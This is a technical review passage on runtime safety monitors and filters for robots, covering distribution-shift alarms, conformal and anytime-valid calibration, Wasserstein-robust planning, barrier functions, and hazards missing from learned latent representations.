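The last filter, which does not separate disagreement from expected noise, had the fewest failures, but it replaced half of all actions and left more than a quarter of the tasks unfinished. UNISafe prevented nearly as many failures and let the robot finish more often. With a different policy, trained by imitation, UNISafe reduced failures from 44% to 15%, but 28% of the runs were unfinished.

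On a real robot arm playing Jenga, the experimenters replayed 50 recorded action sequences that had made the tower collapse. The tower collapsed in 82% of the replays with the filter for known failures and in 8% with UNISafe. However, every sequence ought to trigger a filter, so the replays do not measure how often one would interrupt good play.

Disagreement also helps more when the training data contain few failures. In a version of the car task with an obstacle, and with no random runs in the training data, UNISafe was 84% accurate while the filter for known failures was at chance level (50%). Adding 500 random runs, some of which crashed, brought both filters to 97%. Disagreement still misses errors that all the networks share.

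### Shifts that do no harm

A robot moved to a brighter warehouse may produce unfamiliar latent states and still work perfectly. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) distinguishes changes in what the data mean from covariate shifts, in which weather, lighting or the sensor changes the data but not their meaning. Either kind of change can produce a large distance.

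Lin, Dutta and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios*, simulated a cart that balances a pole. They varied gravity and the pole's length and mass, and ran 100 simulations for each setting. In many settings, the cart's movements became very improbable compared with those in training, yet a controller with a single hidden layer kept the pole upright. A monitor that raised an alarm for every unusual movement would have stopped a working system.

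Safe runs usually far outnumber dangerous ones, which makes the problem worse. Suppose one run in 1,000 is dangerous and the monitor always detects it. With a false-alarm rate of 5%, the monitor also interrupts about 50 safe runs, and a harmless shift could raise that number to nearly all 999. Lin and Lee point to medical monitors, where excessive caution has led to alarm fatigue and put patients at risk. They add that a system that stops whenever something looks unfamiliar may leave nobody in control.

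Lin, Dutta and colleagues propose predicting safety violations directly, without considering how familiar the situation is. An engineer writes the safety requirement as a formula, for instance that a car must stay at least 0.3 metres from every wall. A network predicts the car's next five states from its last five, and the program computes the smallest predicted clearance. It raises an alarm if this clearance is less than 0.3 metres plus a margin for prediction errors.

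The monitor was tested on a small simulated car in a corridor and a racing car in traffic. The corridor car lost five of its 21 laser range readings in one test and received noisy readings in another. The racing car trained with one other vehicle and was tested with up to five. In the table, recall is the share of violations that the monitor predicted, and precision is the share of alarms that were correct.

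| Monitor | Missing readings: recall | precision | Noisy readings: recall | precision | More traffic: recall | precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No margin | 0.48 | 1.00 | 0.79 | 0.97 | 0.82 | 0.71 |
| Fixed conformal margin | 0.56 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.79 | 0.90 | 0.67 |
| Adaptive margin | 0.56 | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.61 | 0.97 | 0.54 |
| Adaptive margin and retraining | 0.94 | 0.76 | 0.98 | 0.79 | 0.98 | 0.59 |

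The full method predicted nearly all violations, and its alarms came an average of 4.75 to 4.93 steps ahead, out of a possible five. But false alarms remain common. In heavier traffic, about four in ten alarms were wrong, even though this monitor checks only for actual violations.

With missing readings, almost all of the improvement came from retraining the predictor on runs from the new conditions in which it had made large errors. A simulator can easily produce the crashes that were among those runs, but on a real road the first crashes would have to happen before the monitor could learn from them.

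The main objection to this approach is that someone has to specify the hazard. A monitor that computes the distance to walls cannot warn of a wet floor, whereas a shift monitor might, if the wet floor changes the latent state. Lin and colleagues also assume that the monitor is given the car's state, the map and the position of every obstacle without error. A robot that relies on camera images has to estimate these, which is a large part of the problem, and its estimates are most likely to be wrong when the images are unfamiliar.

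The two kinds of monitor therefore cover different failures. Direct prediction is better for hazards that an engineer can define and measure, while a shift alarm warns that the measurements or predictions may no longer be reliable. UNISafe combines the two. In block pulling, this led to a third fewer failures than with known hazards alone, but five times as many interventions.

### When deployment differs from calibration

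Conformal calibration limits false alarms only if new safe runs resemble the calibration runs. If the total variation distance between the two groups' score distributions is $t$, the false-alarm rate can be as high as $\alpha+t$, where $\alpha$ is the intended limit. With $\alpha=0.1$ and $t=0.3$, the rate could reach 40% instead of 10%.

Robust conformal prediction uses a wider margin to allow for a shift in advance, but the shift it allows for must be smaller than the target error rate. In the tests by Lin and colleagues, the target error rate was 10%, and the estimated total variation distance was above 0.1 in every setting. The guarantee therefore did not apply, and the margins covered fewer than the intended 90% of prediction errors.

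Their adaptive margin needs no assumption about the shift. The program adjusts the error rate $\delta_t$ that it aims for after each step:

$$\delta_{t+1}=\delta_t+\gamma\,(\delta-e_t)$$

Here $\delta$ is the long-run target, $\gamma$ is a learning rate, and $e_t$ is 1 if the latest error was larger than the margin (a miss) and 0 otherwise. With $\delta=0.1$ and $\gamma=0.005$, a miss lowers $\delta_t$ by 0.0045, which widens the margin, and a success raises it by 0.0005. These changes cancel out when one step in ten is a miss.

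The guarantee is that over $T$ steps, the share of misses is at most

$$\delta+\frac{\delta+\gamma}{T\gamma}$$

With these settings, the second term is $21/T$. The limit is 20.5% after 200 steps, the length of the longest run in the corridor, and takes 2,100 steps to fall to 11%. It applies only to the average, so all of the misses allowed over those 2,100 steps, about 230, could come in a row just before a crash. In the experiments, the share of steps that met the safety requirement dropped suddenly at difficult places such as sharp corners.

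Adaptation also needs feedback. The program can update the margin because, a few steps later, it can check how close the car came to the wall. A monitor that measures only a latent distance lacks this feedback, since an uneventful run after a large distance could mean either that the alarm was false or that the system avoided a real danger by chance.

The safety filter can make its calibration data unrepresentative. *When World Models Lie* points out that calibration runs may not include the recovery actions that a filter takes. In the block-pulling task, UNISafe replaced 38% of the actions, so a typical run with the filter may differ considerably from the held-out runs that set its threshold. An engineer can reduce this problem by collecting new calibration runs with the filter switched on, but a new threshold makes the filter intervene at different times, which changes the runs again. *When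 World Models Lie* instead updates its estimate of the world model's error during operation and plans for the worst prediction within the estimated error range.

### Monitors that allow continuous checking

A monitor that tests a new window at every step has many chances to raise a false alarm. If each test has a 5% false-alarm rate and the windows are independent, the probability of at least one false alarm in 100 tests is $1-0.95^{100}$, or 99.4%. Setting the threshold from the largest distance in each calibration run accounts for the repeated tests, but only for runs of similar length. A threshold from ten-minute runs would be too low for a robot that works all day.

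An anytime-valid monitor limits the probability of a false alarm over a whole run, however long it lasts and however often the program checks. Cao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates*, construct one that works like a series of bets. The hypothesis under test is that a safety score does not rise on average from one step to the next. Their score is a learned barrier function, which is high in unsafe states. Let $\delta_{t+1}$ now be the change in the score at the next step. The monitor starts with one unit of money and multiplies it at each step by

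$$E_{t+1}=1+\lambda_t\,\delta_{t+1}$$

The program chooses the stake $\lambda_t\ge 0$ before it observes the change, and keeps it small enough that the factor cannot be negative. If the hypothesis is true, the total does not grow on average, whatever stakes the program chooses. By Ville's inequality, the probability that the total ever reaches $1/\alpha$ is then at most $\alpha$. For $\alpha=0.05$, the alarm sounds when the total reaches 20. A single jump has little lasting effect, but if every step multiplies the total by 1.1, it reaches 20 after 32 steps.

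The same construction could monitor a latent distance $d_t$. Suppose that in safe operation, the expected distance at the next step is at most 0.4, whatever has happened so far. The factor $1+\lambda_t(d_{t+1}-0.4)$ is then a valid bet, and it cannot become negative if $\lambda_t$ is at most 2.5. With a stake of $\lambda_t=1$, a distance that stays at 0.5 triggers the alarm after 32 steps. However, the assumption may fail, because a safe robot could have a distance above 0.4 throughout a long bend. Raising the limit to cover every bend would make the monitor slower to raise an alarm everywhere else.

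A monitor that waits for evidence to accumulate also handles sudden faults poorly. Even at the maximum stake, one observation can trigger the alarm from a total of 1 only if the distance reaches 8. If earlier losing bets have reduced the total to 0.01, growth by a factor of 1.1 per step takes 80 steps to trigger the alarm instead of 32. Cao and colleagues adapt the stake to recent data and let the designer vary the threshold over a run of known length. One setting makes the monitor more cautious at the start and keeps the 5% limit, while another detects problems earlier but allows more false alarms.

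They also tested the monitor on a robot policy that turns camera images and written instructions into movements. The monitor, combined with a prepared intervention, reduced the number of unsafe runs, and the extra computation took 0.43 milliseconds per step. An alarm from this monitor is evidence that the safety score no longer behaves as its designers assumed, which may happen well before a failure or without one.

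## Can a controller use the distance to stay clear of unsafe states?

A controller can use the distance to choose what a robot does next, rather than only to raise an alarm. It can reject plans that take the state distribution too far from a safe one, plan for every distribution within some distance of its estimate, or limit how fast a safety margin shrinks. Most such methods work in physical coordinates, where an engineer can specify an obstacle's position in metres. The few that work in a learned latent space have much weaker guarantees.

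### The distance as a constraint

The fleet of vehicles described earlier counts as safe when its distribution over a city stays close to a prescribed one. Jusup and colleagues write this as a function that must never become negative:

$$h(\mu)=C-D(\mu,\nu_0)$$

Here $\mu$ is the current distribution of vehicles, $\nu_0$ is the prescribed one, and $C$ is the largest permitted distance. $D$ can be any distance between distributions. With the Wasserstein distance, the constraint becomes $h=C-W_1(\mu,\nu_0)\ge 0$. The constraint applies at every time step, so good coverage in the morning cannot make up for a district without vehicles in the evening.

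The operator has to learn how traffic moves, so the distribution $\tilde\mu$ that its model predicts may be wrong. If $\tilde\mu$ is within $e$ of the true distribution, the triangle inequality gives $W_1(\mu,\nu_0)\le W_1(\tilde\mu,\nu_0)+e$, so a plan is safe if $h(\tilde\mu)\ge e$. Jusup and colleagues use the model's epistemic uncertainty to set such a margin. If $e$ is larger than $C$, no plan can meet this condition. The constraint also allows a few vehicles to be far from where they should be. For example, a limit of 0.1 km allows 10 vehicles out of 1,000 to be 10 km away.

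Keeping away from unsafe states is harder to express as a distance. *Verification in the Loop* trains a controller with parameters $\theta$ by computing the set of states it can reach. It treats the states reachable at the last time step as a uniform distribution $r_\theta$, does the same for the goal ($g$) and the unsafe region ($u$), and minimizes

$$W_1(r_\theta,g)-\lambda\,W_1(r_\theta,u)$$

The algorithm changes the parameters slightly in both directions, recomputes the reachable set each time, and moves toward the better result.

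A controller can have a large distance from $u$ and still enter the unsafe region. Suppose the hazard lies between 9 and 10 on a line. A controller whose final states are spread evenly between 7 and 8 has a $W_1$ distance of 2 from the hazard and never enters it. If its final states were spread evenly from 0 to 10, the distance would rise to 4.5, although 10% of them would be unsafe. The size of the hazard also distorts the distance. If the hazard extended from 9 to 29, the first controller's distance would rise from 2 to 11.5, although the nearest unsafe state would still be at 9.

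For this reason, the method also requires that the reachable set and the unsafe region never intersect. This requirement provides the guarantee, and the Wasserstein distance only guides the search. Both the fleet constraint and this method use physical coordinates. In a latent space, the verifier would need exact bounds on the world model's errors to compute a reachable set guaranteed to contain the real one.

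### Planning for the worst distribution in a ball

An ambiguity set contains all distributions within a distance $\varepsilon$ of an estimate $\hat P$. A robust planner accepts a plan only if the probability of a collision stays below a limit $p$ for every distribution in the set:

$$\sup_{Q:\;W_1(Q,\hat P)\le\varepsilon} Q(\text{unsafe})\le p$$

A larger radius forces the robot to stay farther from obstacles. If the estimate puts the robot at a single point, at distance $d$ from an obstacle, the earlier worst-case calculation shows that a share $\varepsilon/d$ of the probability can lie at the obstacle. To keep the collision probability within a limit $p$, the robot must therefore stay at least $\varepsilon/p$ away, which is 100 times the radius for a 1% limit. With $W_2$ the required distance is $\varepsilon/\sqrt p$, or 10 times the radius, though the $W_2$ radius for the same data is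 usually larger.

The radius has to be large enough for the ball to contain the true distribution. Gracia, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Safe Motion Planning Under Unknown Disturbances*, compute it from $N$ independent samples as

$$\varepsilon=g+\phi\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\beta)}{2N}}$$

where $\phi$ is the diameter of the region that the state can occupy and $g$ is a bound on the average sampling error. The second term allows for an unlucky sample, and $\beta$ limits how often the luck is worse than that. For $\phi$ = 1 metre and $\beta$ = 0.001, this term is 1.9 cm with 10,000 samples, so a 1% collision limit would require a clearance of 1.9 metres. With 100 million samples, the required clearance drops to 1.9 cm. Gracia and colleagues used 100 million.

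The first term, $g$, depends on the number of dimensions. Up to constants and logarithmic factors, 100 million samples reduce it by a factor of about 10,000 in two dimensions but only 10 in eight. Gracia and colleagues therefore estimate only the quantities in the constraints. For a simulated drone with eight state variables, they learned one two-dimensional ambiguity set for its position in the plane and another for its control effort.

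They also avoid estimating a new distribution for every plan. In the linear systems they consider, a feedback controller keeps the robot near a planned path, and the distribution of its deviation from that path does not depend on the path. The program estimates this distribution at 20 time steps from recorded trajectories and bounds how much it can change between those steps. Because the feedback makes the deviations settle, the resulting "ambiguity tube" is valid for plans of any length. During planning, the program only has to shift the tube along each candidate path.

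The table compares this planner with two that use only the mean and covariance of the noise. Those two must allow for every distribution with the same mean and covariance, however much data is available. Each planner had 100 attempts of up to 300 seconds in each setting.

| Setting | Noise | Better of the two mean-and-covariance planners | Wasserstein planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random obstacles | Gaussian | 25% | 81% |
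| Random obstacles | non-Gaussian | 9% | 76% |
| Passage of width 0.5 | non-Gaussian | 0% | 100% |
| Passage of width 0.3 | Gaussian | 0% | 100% |
| Passage of width 0.3 | non-Gaussian | 0% | 33% |
| Passage of width 0.18 | Gaussian | 0% | 97% |

In simulations of the plans it found, 99–100% of runs succeeded. Where there was plenty of space, the simpler planners also found a path nearly every time and were usually faster. The exact worst-case check averaged more than 100 seconds per plan when used alone. The planner in the table first tries a quick check with a ball around the planned position and learns when the exact check is worth the time.

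### Nonlinear systems

The tube depends on linear dynamics. In a nonlinear system, the radius can compound as a world model's errors do, by a factor of up to $L$ per step, where $L$ is the most that one step can multiply the distance between two states. *Learn-To-Propagate* (Figueiredo, Jungers and colleagues, 2026) tests a simulated tractor with a trailer, for which $L$ is 1.21. Over 90 steps, that factor alone would enlarge the radius about 28 million times.

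Their planner avoids this by estimating the distribution again along the way. It grows a tree of possible plans, picks a promising point in it, and simulates the plan up to that point with new samples of the starting state and the noise. The resulting states give a new estimate with a small radius, and the planner grows the next tree from that estimate. Successful plans for the tractor used about ten such estimates over about 92 steps, or roughly one every nine steps, and $1.21^9$ is only about 5.6.

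The estimates are coarse because the program divides the sampled region into only two or four cells and represents the distribution by one point per cell. It then computes how far the true distribution could be from these points, given the statistical uncertainty about each cell's share of the probability, and adds an allowance for probability outside the region.

The planner succeeded in all 20 trials on each of five simulated systems, with average planning times from 0.08 seconds to 56 seconds. It never succeeded without the repeated estimates. A planner that simulates 1,000 particles and pads the region they occupy succeeded in 0%, 85%, 80%, 0% and 100% of trials on the same systems. Figueiredo and colleagues ran 5,000 simulations with the plans and saw no collisions, so the true collision probability at any step is probably below 0.06%.

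Both guarantees limit the risk at each time step, not over the whole run. With a limit of 1% per step, a plan with 50 steps could collide in up to half of all runs. The simulations suggest that the actual risk is far lower, but the theorem does not guarantee this. The tractor's dynamics are also modeled by a neural network, so the guarantees would carry over to a real vehicle only as far as the network is accurate.

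These planners work in physical coordinates, and sampling error would make them hard to move to a latent space. In the 544 dimensions of the simulated car's latent state, 100 million samples would reduce $g$ by only about 3% compared with a single sample. An engineer could follow the drone example and estimate only the distribution of a one-dimensional learned safety score. The ball would then be small, but the guarantee would apply to the score, and connecting the score to real collisions would require a separate argument.

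### Barrier functions

A barrier function $h$ is positive in safe states and negative in unsafe ones, and a controller that uses it limits how fast $h$ may fall. A common form of the condition is

$$\dot h(x,u)\ge-\gamma\,h(x)$$

where $\dot h$ is the rate at which $h$ changes when the robot takes action $u$ in state $x$. Suppose $h$ is the distance to a wall and $\gamma$ is 1 per second. At 10 metres the robot may approach at up to 10 metres per second, and at 1 metre only at 1 metre per second. The distance can shrink by at most a fixed proportion per second, so it never reaches zero.

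The condition can be used to correct the actions of any other controller. At each step, an optimizer looks for the action that satisfies the condition and is closest to the one the controller proposed. For many robots, this is a quadratic program, which a computer can solve about 1,000 times per second.

Finding $h$ is the difficult part. *In-Distribution Barrier Functions* (Castañeda, Nishimura and colleagues, 2023) explains that the distance to an obstacle is often not a valid choice. A heavy vehicle that is 1 metre from a wall and moving fast cannot slow down enough to satisfy the condition, so $h$ must already be negative there. The standard version also needs the exact state and an exact model of the dynamics.

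*Distributionally Safe Reinforcement Learning under Model Uncertainty* (Chriat and Sun, 2023) combines a barrier with an ambiguity set. An unknown disturbance, such as wind, adds to the robot's velocity, and the ambiguity set contains every distribution of that disturbance within a Wasserstein distance $\rho$ of the expected one. The barrier condition must hold on average for the worst of these distributions. In the wall example, the worst distribution shifts every disturbance toward the wall by $\rho$, so the permitted speed falls from $\gamma h$ to $\gamma h-\rho$. With $\rho$ = 0.2 metres per second, the robot may approach at 0.8 instead of 1 metre per second when it is 1 metre away, and must stop approaching at 20 cm.

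Because this condition uses an average, it protects poorly against rare events. The controller makes the same allowance for gusts of 20 metres per second that blow 1% of the time as for a steady breeze of 0.2 metres per second, but a single gust could push the robot into the wall.

### Barriers on beliefs

Han, Vahs and Tumova (2025), in *Risk-Aware Robot Control in Dynamic Environments Using Belief Control Barrier Functions*, address rare events by applying the barrier to the worst part of a belief. In their simulations, an underwater robot must avoid a moving object it cannot currently see. Samples represent the belief about the object's position, and the program computes the safety margin for each one. One version of the barrier uses the value-at-risk, the margin that only the worst 10% of the belief falls below. Another uses the conditional value-at-risk, the average margin within that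 worst 10%.

Because these quantities come from a limited number of samples, the program uses lower bounds that hold with 95% confidence. With 200 samples, for example, it takes the 13th smallest margin instead of the 20th. The table compares the results with those of a barrier that uses a lower bound on the average margin over the whole belief, with 100 runs for each setting. In the remaining runs, the robot did not reach its target in time.

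| Barrier based on | Collisions, 200 samples | Target reached, 200 samples | Collisions, 5,000 samples | Target reached, 5,000 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value-at-risk | 3 | 97 | 1 | 99 |
| Conditional value-at-risk | 0 | 91 | 1 | 94 |
| Average | 54 | 46 | 72 | 28 |

The beliefs had several peaks, and the average margin hid the smaller ones. More samples made the average-based barrier worse, probably because its lower bound had been unintentionally conservative and became less so as it moved closer to the average.

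The belief can also be wrong. When the object moved 20% faster than assumed, there were 11 collisions in 100 runs with the value-at-risk barrier. Han and colleagues reduced this to 1 by allowing for the true probability of falling below any given margin being up to 0.09 higher than estimated. The program then uses the worst 1% of the belief instead of the worst 10%, which takes at least 299 samples.

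This allowance is a one-sided Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance between margins, not a Wasserstein distance between beliefs, but the earlier inequality for distributions without sharp peaks relates the two. If the margin has the same peak density as a Gaussian with a standard deviation of 0.5 metres, an allowance of 0.09 is guaranteed to cover $W_1$ shifts in the object's position only up to about 5 mm. In the experiment, the object was about 21 cm from its predicted position after one second, so the inequality could not have guaranteed the good result.

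### Fusing sensors with a Wasserstein average

A controller also needs a single belief when its sensors disagree. Chang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Aware Safe Control with Multi-Modal Sensing for Dynamic Obstacle Avoidance*, combine an obstacle's position from a camera, a laser scanner and radio messages between vehicles. Each source provides a Gaussian $\mu_s$ with a weight $\lambda_s$, and the fused belief is the Wasserstein barycenter, the distribution that minimizes

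$$\sum_s \lambda_s\,W_2^2(\mu,\mu_s)$$

The fused belief's mean is the weighted average of the three means, and on a single coordinate its standard deviation is the weighted average of the three standard deviations. The program draws samples from the fused belief and applies a barrier to the conditional value-at-risk.

This average gives a more cautious estimate than Bayes' rule when the sensors agree. If three independent sensors each have a standard deviation of 0.5 metres, the Bayesian estimate has a standard deviation of 0.29 metres, while the barycenter's stays at 0.5. The extra caution is an advantage if the sensors share an error, because their agreement is then weaker evidence than agreement between independent sensors.

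When sensors disagree, averaging their beliefs can hide a danger. Suppose two sensors place a pedestrian at 0 and a third at 3 metres, with equal weights. The barycenter is centred at 1 metre, where no sensor detected anyone, and its standard deviation is still 0.5. It gives a probability of about 0.003% to positions beyond 3 metres. A barrier based on the worst 5% of this belief would barely reflect the third sensor's report. Keeping the three Gaussians separate would preserve that report.

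Chang and colleagues report that their method's success rate was on average 12.7% higher than a standard barrier controller's, and they also ran it on a full-scale vehicle. Like the belief barriers, the method uses physical positions, so it relies on other software to detect the obstacle and estimate its position.

### Staying near safe demonstrations in latent space

Castañeda and colleagues learn a barrier function directly from images, using only safe demonstrations as training data. An autoencoder compresses each image into a latent state, and a second network learns how actions change that state. The barrier network then learns to output positive values for latent states from the demonstrations and negative values elsewhere.

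The program has no examples of unsafe states, so it has to generate its own negative examples. It trains a model of which actions the demonstrator tends to choose in each state, picks actions that are improbable under this model, and predicts the state each would lead to one step later. It treats these predicted states as unsafe in training, though some may be harmless, since a demonstrator can avoid an action for reasons other than danger. The barrier therefore marks the edge of familiar behaviour, and it prevents accidents only to the extent that they lie outside that edge. It uses a learned score rather than an explicit distance between distributions.

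In one simulation, seen from above, a round robot had to cross a room with an obstacle. In another, a car had to drive through a corridor using a forward-facing camera. The proposed actions took no account of the obstacles. Intervention is the sum of the squared changes the filter made to these actions.

| Filter | Room: time in violation | Room: intervention | Corridor: time in collision | Corridor: intervention |
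|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.7% | 0 | 81.0% | 0 |
| In-distribution barrier | 0.3% | 109 | 1.6% | 278 |
| Only probable actions, strictest threshold | 2.5% | 189 | 8.8% | 751 |
| Disagreement between models, best threshold | 42.9% | 53 | 78.6% | 43 |

The barrier was safer than the filter that allowed only probable actions, and it changed the actions less, even though that filter had access to the true state. Limiting disagreement between models hardly helped. UNISafe, the latent safety filter described earlier, gained much more from using disagreement, but it also trains a fallback policy that avoids uncertain states many steps ahead. The disagreement filter in the table checked one step ahead and let the proposed action through if none of 200 random alternatives passed.

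Castañeda and colleagues state that their method has no theoretical guarantee. Training encourages the barrier condition only at the sampled latent states, and the condition can fail anywhere between them. Even if it held everywhere, it would hold for the learned dynamics, but not necessarily for the real ones.

### Avoiding an image of the hazard

*AnySafe* instead steers the robot away from a hazard that the user specifies with an image, such as objects swept into the wrong part of a table. The world model encodes this image and the robot's current situation as latent states. Similarity between these states did not match people's judgments well enough, so an additional network, trained on labelled examples, maps them to vectors that emphasize features relevant to failure. The program then computes the cosine similarity of the two vectors, which is 1 if they point in the same direction and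 0 if they are perpendicular.

For vectors scaled to length 1, cosine similarity is equivalent to a distance:

$$\|a-b\|^2=2-2\cos(a,b)$$

A similarity of 0.9 corresponds to a distance of about 0.45. This distance is also the Wasserstein distance between two beliefs that each put all their probability on a single state, so *AnySafe* measures how close the robot is to the hazard but not how uncertain the latent state is.

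To choose actions, *AnySafe* learns a safety value function of the kind described earlier. The function predicts how similar the situation will become to the hazard image even if the robot does its best to avoid it. During training, any image in the data can serve as the hazard, so the user can choose a new one later without retraining. If a proposed action leads to a state whose value is on the unsafe side of a threshold, a fallback policy takes over. In tests with a simulated car and a real robot arm sweeping a table, the filter performed about as well as filters trained for one fixed hazard.

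Conformal calibration sets the similarity threshold from pairs of images that a person has labelled as showing the same failure. New pairs of the same kind then pass the threshold with at least a chosen probability, such as 90%. Unlike the alarm calibration described earlier, this limits missed failures but not false alarms.

The guarantee also covers only the similarity measure. *AnySafe* applies the same threshold to the value function, assuming that the errors in learning that function are small. Calibrating the value function directly would require labels for states from which failure is unavoidable, but a single image rarely shows whether a robot can still avoid failure.

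## What happens when the representation leaves the hazard out?

A robot arm holds a pan of wax over a hotplate, and its only sensor is an ordinary colour camera. Wax at a safe temperature and wax that has overheated can look the same. If the images are the same, the encoder computes the same latent distribution $\mu$ for both, and the distance between them is

$$D(\mu_{\text{safe}},\mu_{\text{hot}})=D(\mu,\mu)=0$$

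This proof uses only the definition of a divergence, so it holds for the Wasserstein distance, KL and every other divergence. A more elaborate monitor would not help, because any function of the latent distribution gives the same output for both pans. A better camera can help when noise makes danger look safe, but here even a perfectly sharp colour image might not show the temperature.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Safe World Models*, list three ways different situations can end up with the same internal state. The sensors may not capture the difference, the encoder may compress it away, or the model may fail to use the history, such as how long the pan has been on the plate. The remedy depends on the cause because, as Mootz and colleagues point out, a second encoder can recover information the first one dropped, but not information the camera never recorded.

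### Danger without prediction error

The method in *When World Models Lie* relies on the world model's prediction errors, which cannot reveal a hazard that has no effect on the latent state. Mootz, Nili Ahmadabadi and Akhavian (2026), in *Latent Safety Filters*, prove this with a two-coordinate system in which the encoder keeps only the first coordinate. In one version of their example, the first coordinate stays at 0, the second grows exponentially at a rate of 1 per second, and the system is unsafe once the second exceeds 1. If the second coordinate starts at exactly 0, it stays there and the system is always safe, but if it starts at 0.01, the system becomes unsafe after 4.6 seconds. In both cases the latent state stays at 0 and the world model predicts it perfectly.

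A hidden quantity does less harm if its range is limited. The paper defines the fibre defect as the largest drop in the true safety margin from a chosen reference state to any reachable state with the same latent state. Suppose wax overheats at 75 °C and a thermostat keeps it between 55 and 70 °C. A safety calculation for wax at 55 °C gives a margin of 20 degrees. The defect is 15 degrees, so the margin is at least 5 degrees whatever the true temperature. Without the thermostat, the wax might reach 90 °C. The defect would then be 35 degrees, which is more than the calculated margin, so the calculation would not guarantee safety.

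*Latent Representations for Control Design with Provable Stability and Safety Guarantees* (Lutkus, Wang and colleagues, 2025) counts a latent state as safe only if no unsafe state maps to it. This stricter rule prevents false assurance but can be very conservative. If every image of the pan on the hotplate could show overheated wax, the robot could never hold the pan there.

### Avoiding the sight of failure

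Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *What You Don't Know Can Hurt You*, tested how latent safety filters behave when the representation leaves out the hazard. They distinguish estimation gaps, where the latent state does not reveal whether the system is unsafe now, from prediction gaps, where the model can recognize a failure once it happens but cannot predict it.

The pan of wax is their example of an estimation gap. They trained world models on 180 recorded runs in which a real robot arm moved the pan only up and down. One model received colour images, and another also received infrared images, which show temperature. For each model, they trained a filter consisting of a failure classifier and a fallback policy that was supposed to lift the pan before the wax overheated. In 20 trials each, the colour-only filter lifted the pan 3 times, and the filter with both cameras lifted it every time.

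A simulation shows how the colour-only filter can fail. A cool, stationary vehicle starts on a hot plate and has to leave before it overheats. The colour image shows burns only after the vehicle has left the plate. The fallback policy accelerated off the plate when it had infrared images, but with colour images alone it stayed there, and the vehicle burned without the camera showing it. A monitor that measured the distance from safe colour images would probably have the same problem, giving a low reading while the vehicle overheated and a high one after it drove off.

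### How much do the images reveal?

To find estimation gaps before deployment, Kim and colleagues estimate the mutual information between an image $X$ and the safety label $Y$, which is the amount by which seeing the image reduces uncertainty about the label:

$$I(Y;X)=H(Y)-H(Y\mid X)\;\ge\;H(Y)-H(P,Q)$$

The entropy $H(Y)$ is the uncertainty about the label before seeing the image, and $H(Y\mid X)$ is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. The true conditional probabilities $P$ are unknown, so a linear classifier on the frozen encoder estimates them as $Q$. The classifier's average log loss, the cross-entropy $H(P,Q)$, is at least $H(Y\mid X)$, so $H(Y)-H(P,Q)$ is a lower bound on the information the image gives about the label. Dividing this bound by $H(Y)$ gives a score from 0 (no information) to 1 (complete information).

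This score can detect differences in risk that don't affect accuracy. Suppose 20% of images are unsafe. A classifier that labels every image safe is 80% accurate, but its score is 0. Now suppose the images fall into two equally common kinds, and 5% of one kind and 35% of the other are unsafe. "Safe" is still the best guess for both, so accuracy stays at 80%, but the score rises to 0.15.

| Input | Vehicle: information score | Vehicle: accuracy | Wax: information score | Wax: accuracy |
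|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 0.182 | 86.4% | 0.221 | 87.0% |
| Infrared | 0.909 | 98.2% | 0.801 | 96.9% |
| Both | 0.903 | 98.1% | 0.853 | 97.9% |

The information scores show that the colour images reveal little, despite an accuracy of about 87%. These scores are rough estimates. The vehicle's score is slightly lower with both cameras than with infrared alone, although adding an input cannot reduce the true mutual information. The test set for the wax task contained only four runs. A low score can also mean that a linear classifier was too simple to find the information.

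### Failures that the model cannot foresee

The second diagnostic is an open-loop rollout. The world model receives a few recorded observations, then predicts the rest of a 16-step sequence from the robot's actions, without seeing any new images. The test compares the predicted outcome, safe or unsafe, with what actually happened.

Kim and colleagues used it on a robot that tilts an opaque bottle, which may be empty or contain rice. The camera shows grains that have spilled on the table, but not whether tilting the bottle will spill any. A second model also received data from a touch sensor.

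The two models had almost identical F1 scores, a measure that combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1. The colour-only model scored 0.988 and the model with touch scored 0.991. But most outcomes were easy to predict. The models disagreed on only about 1% of rollouts, and the model with touch was right in 75% of those. Averages were also misleading for the simulated vehicle. Both models wrongly predicted a safe outcome in 1.2% of rollouts, yet only one of the resulting policies left the hot plate.

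Conformal calibration is the proposed remedy for prediction gaps. The experimenters used 50 recorded spills to set each filter's threshold so that it would allow about 12% of the motions that cause a spill. The colour-only filter had to reject any motion with a predicted spill probability of 2% or more, while the filter with touch only had to reject those at 24% or more. The experimenters then tested each filter 50 times with a full bottle and 50 times with an empty one.

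| Filter | Pouring motions allowed, full bottle | Pouring motions allowed, empty bottle |
|---|---|---|
| Colour only | 14% | 18% |
| Colour and touch | 14% | 60% |

The colour-only filter allowed few spills, but only because it stopped most pouring motions whatever the bottle contained.

Another approach is to plan for unfavourable predictions. *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models* (2026) applies this to possible next latent states and reports better safety even when the only uncertainty came from limited observations and an imperfect model.

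### Extra sensors during training

For the pan, Kim and colleagues also trained a model that received only colour images but had to reconstruct both colour and infrared images, so the robot needed no infrared camera after training. With the filter based on this model, the robot lifted the pan in all 20 trials. The model's rollouts had an F1 score of 0.943, compared with 0.986 for the model that received both kinds of image.

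The filter trained with infrared but using only colour had an encoder with an information score of only 0.15, because the training could not add temperature to the colour images. Overheating began at an infrared brightness of 0.75. The filter with both cameras stepped in at an average of 0.70 (standard deviation 0.07), while the colour-only filter stepped in at an average of 0.52 (standard deviation 0.21). The colour-only filter had learned that lifting the pan prevents overheating, but it could not detect when lifting was necessary. A distance computed from its latent states would probably have the same weakness.

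Keeping the extra sensor during operation addresses the problem directly. *Safe-Night VLA* (2026) gives a robot arm a thermal camera and reports better results than colour-only systems on tasks that depend on temperature.

### When the encoder drops what the camera recorded

If the hazard is visible in the images, a different encoder may be enough. In *Domain Feature Collapse*, Yang, Kar and colleagues (2025) studied image classifiers trained on a single domain. A classifier trained only on satellite photographs, for example, learns to distinguish types of land, but its training does not reward it for encoding that the image is a satellite photograph. Its representation of an unrelated image may therefore be close to those of familiar images.

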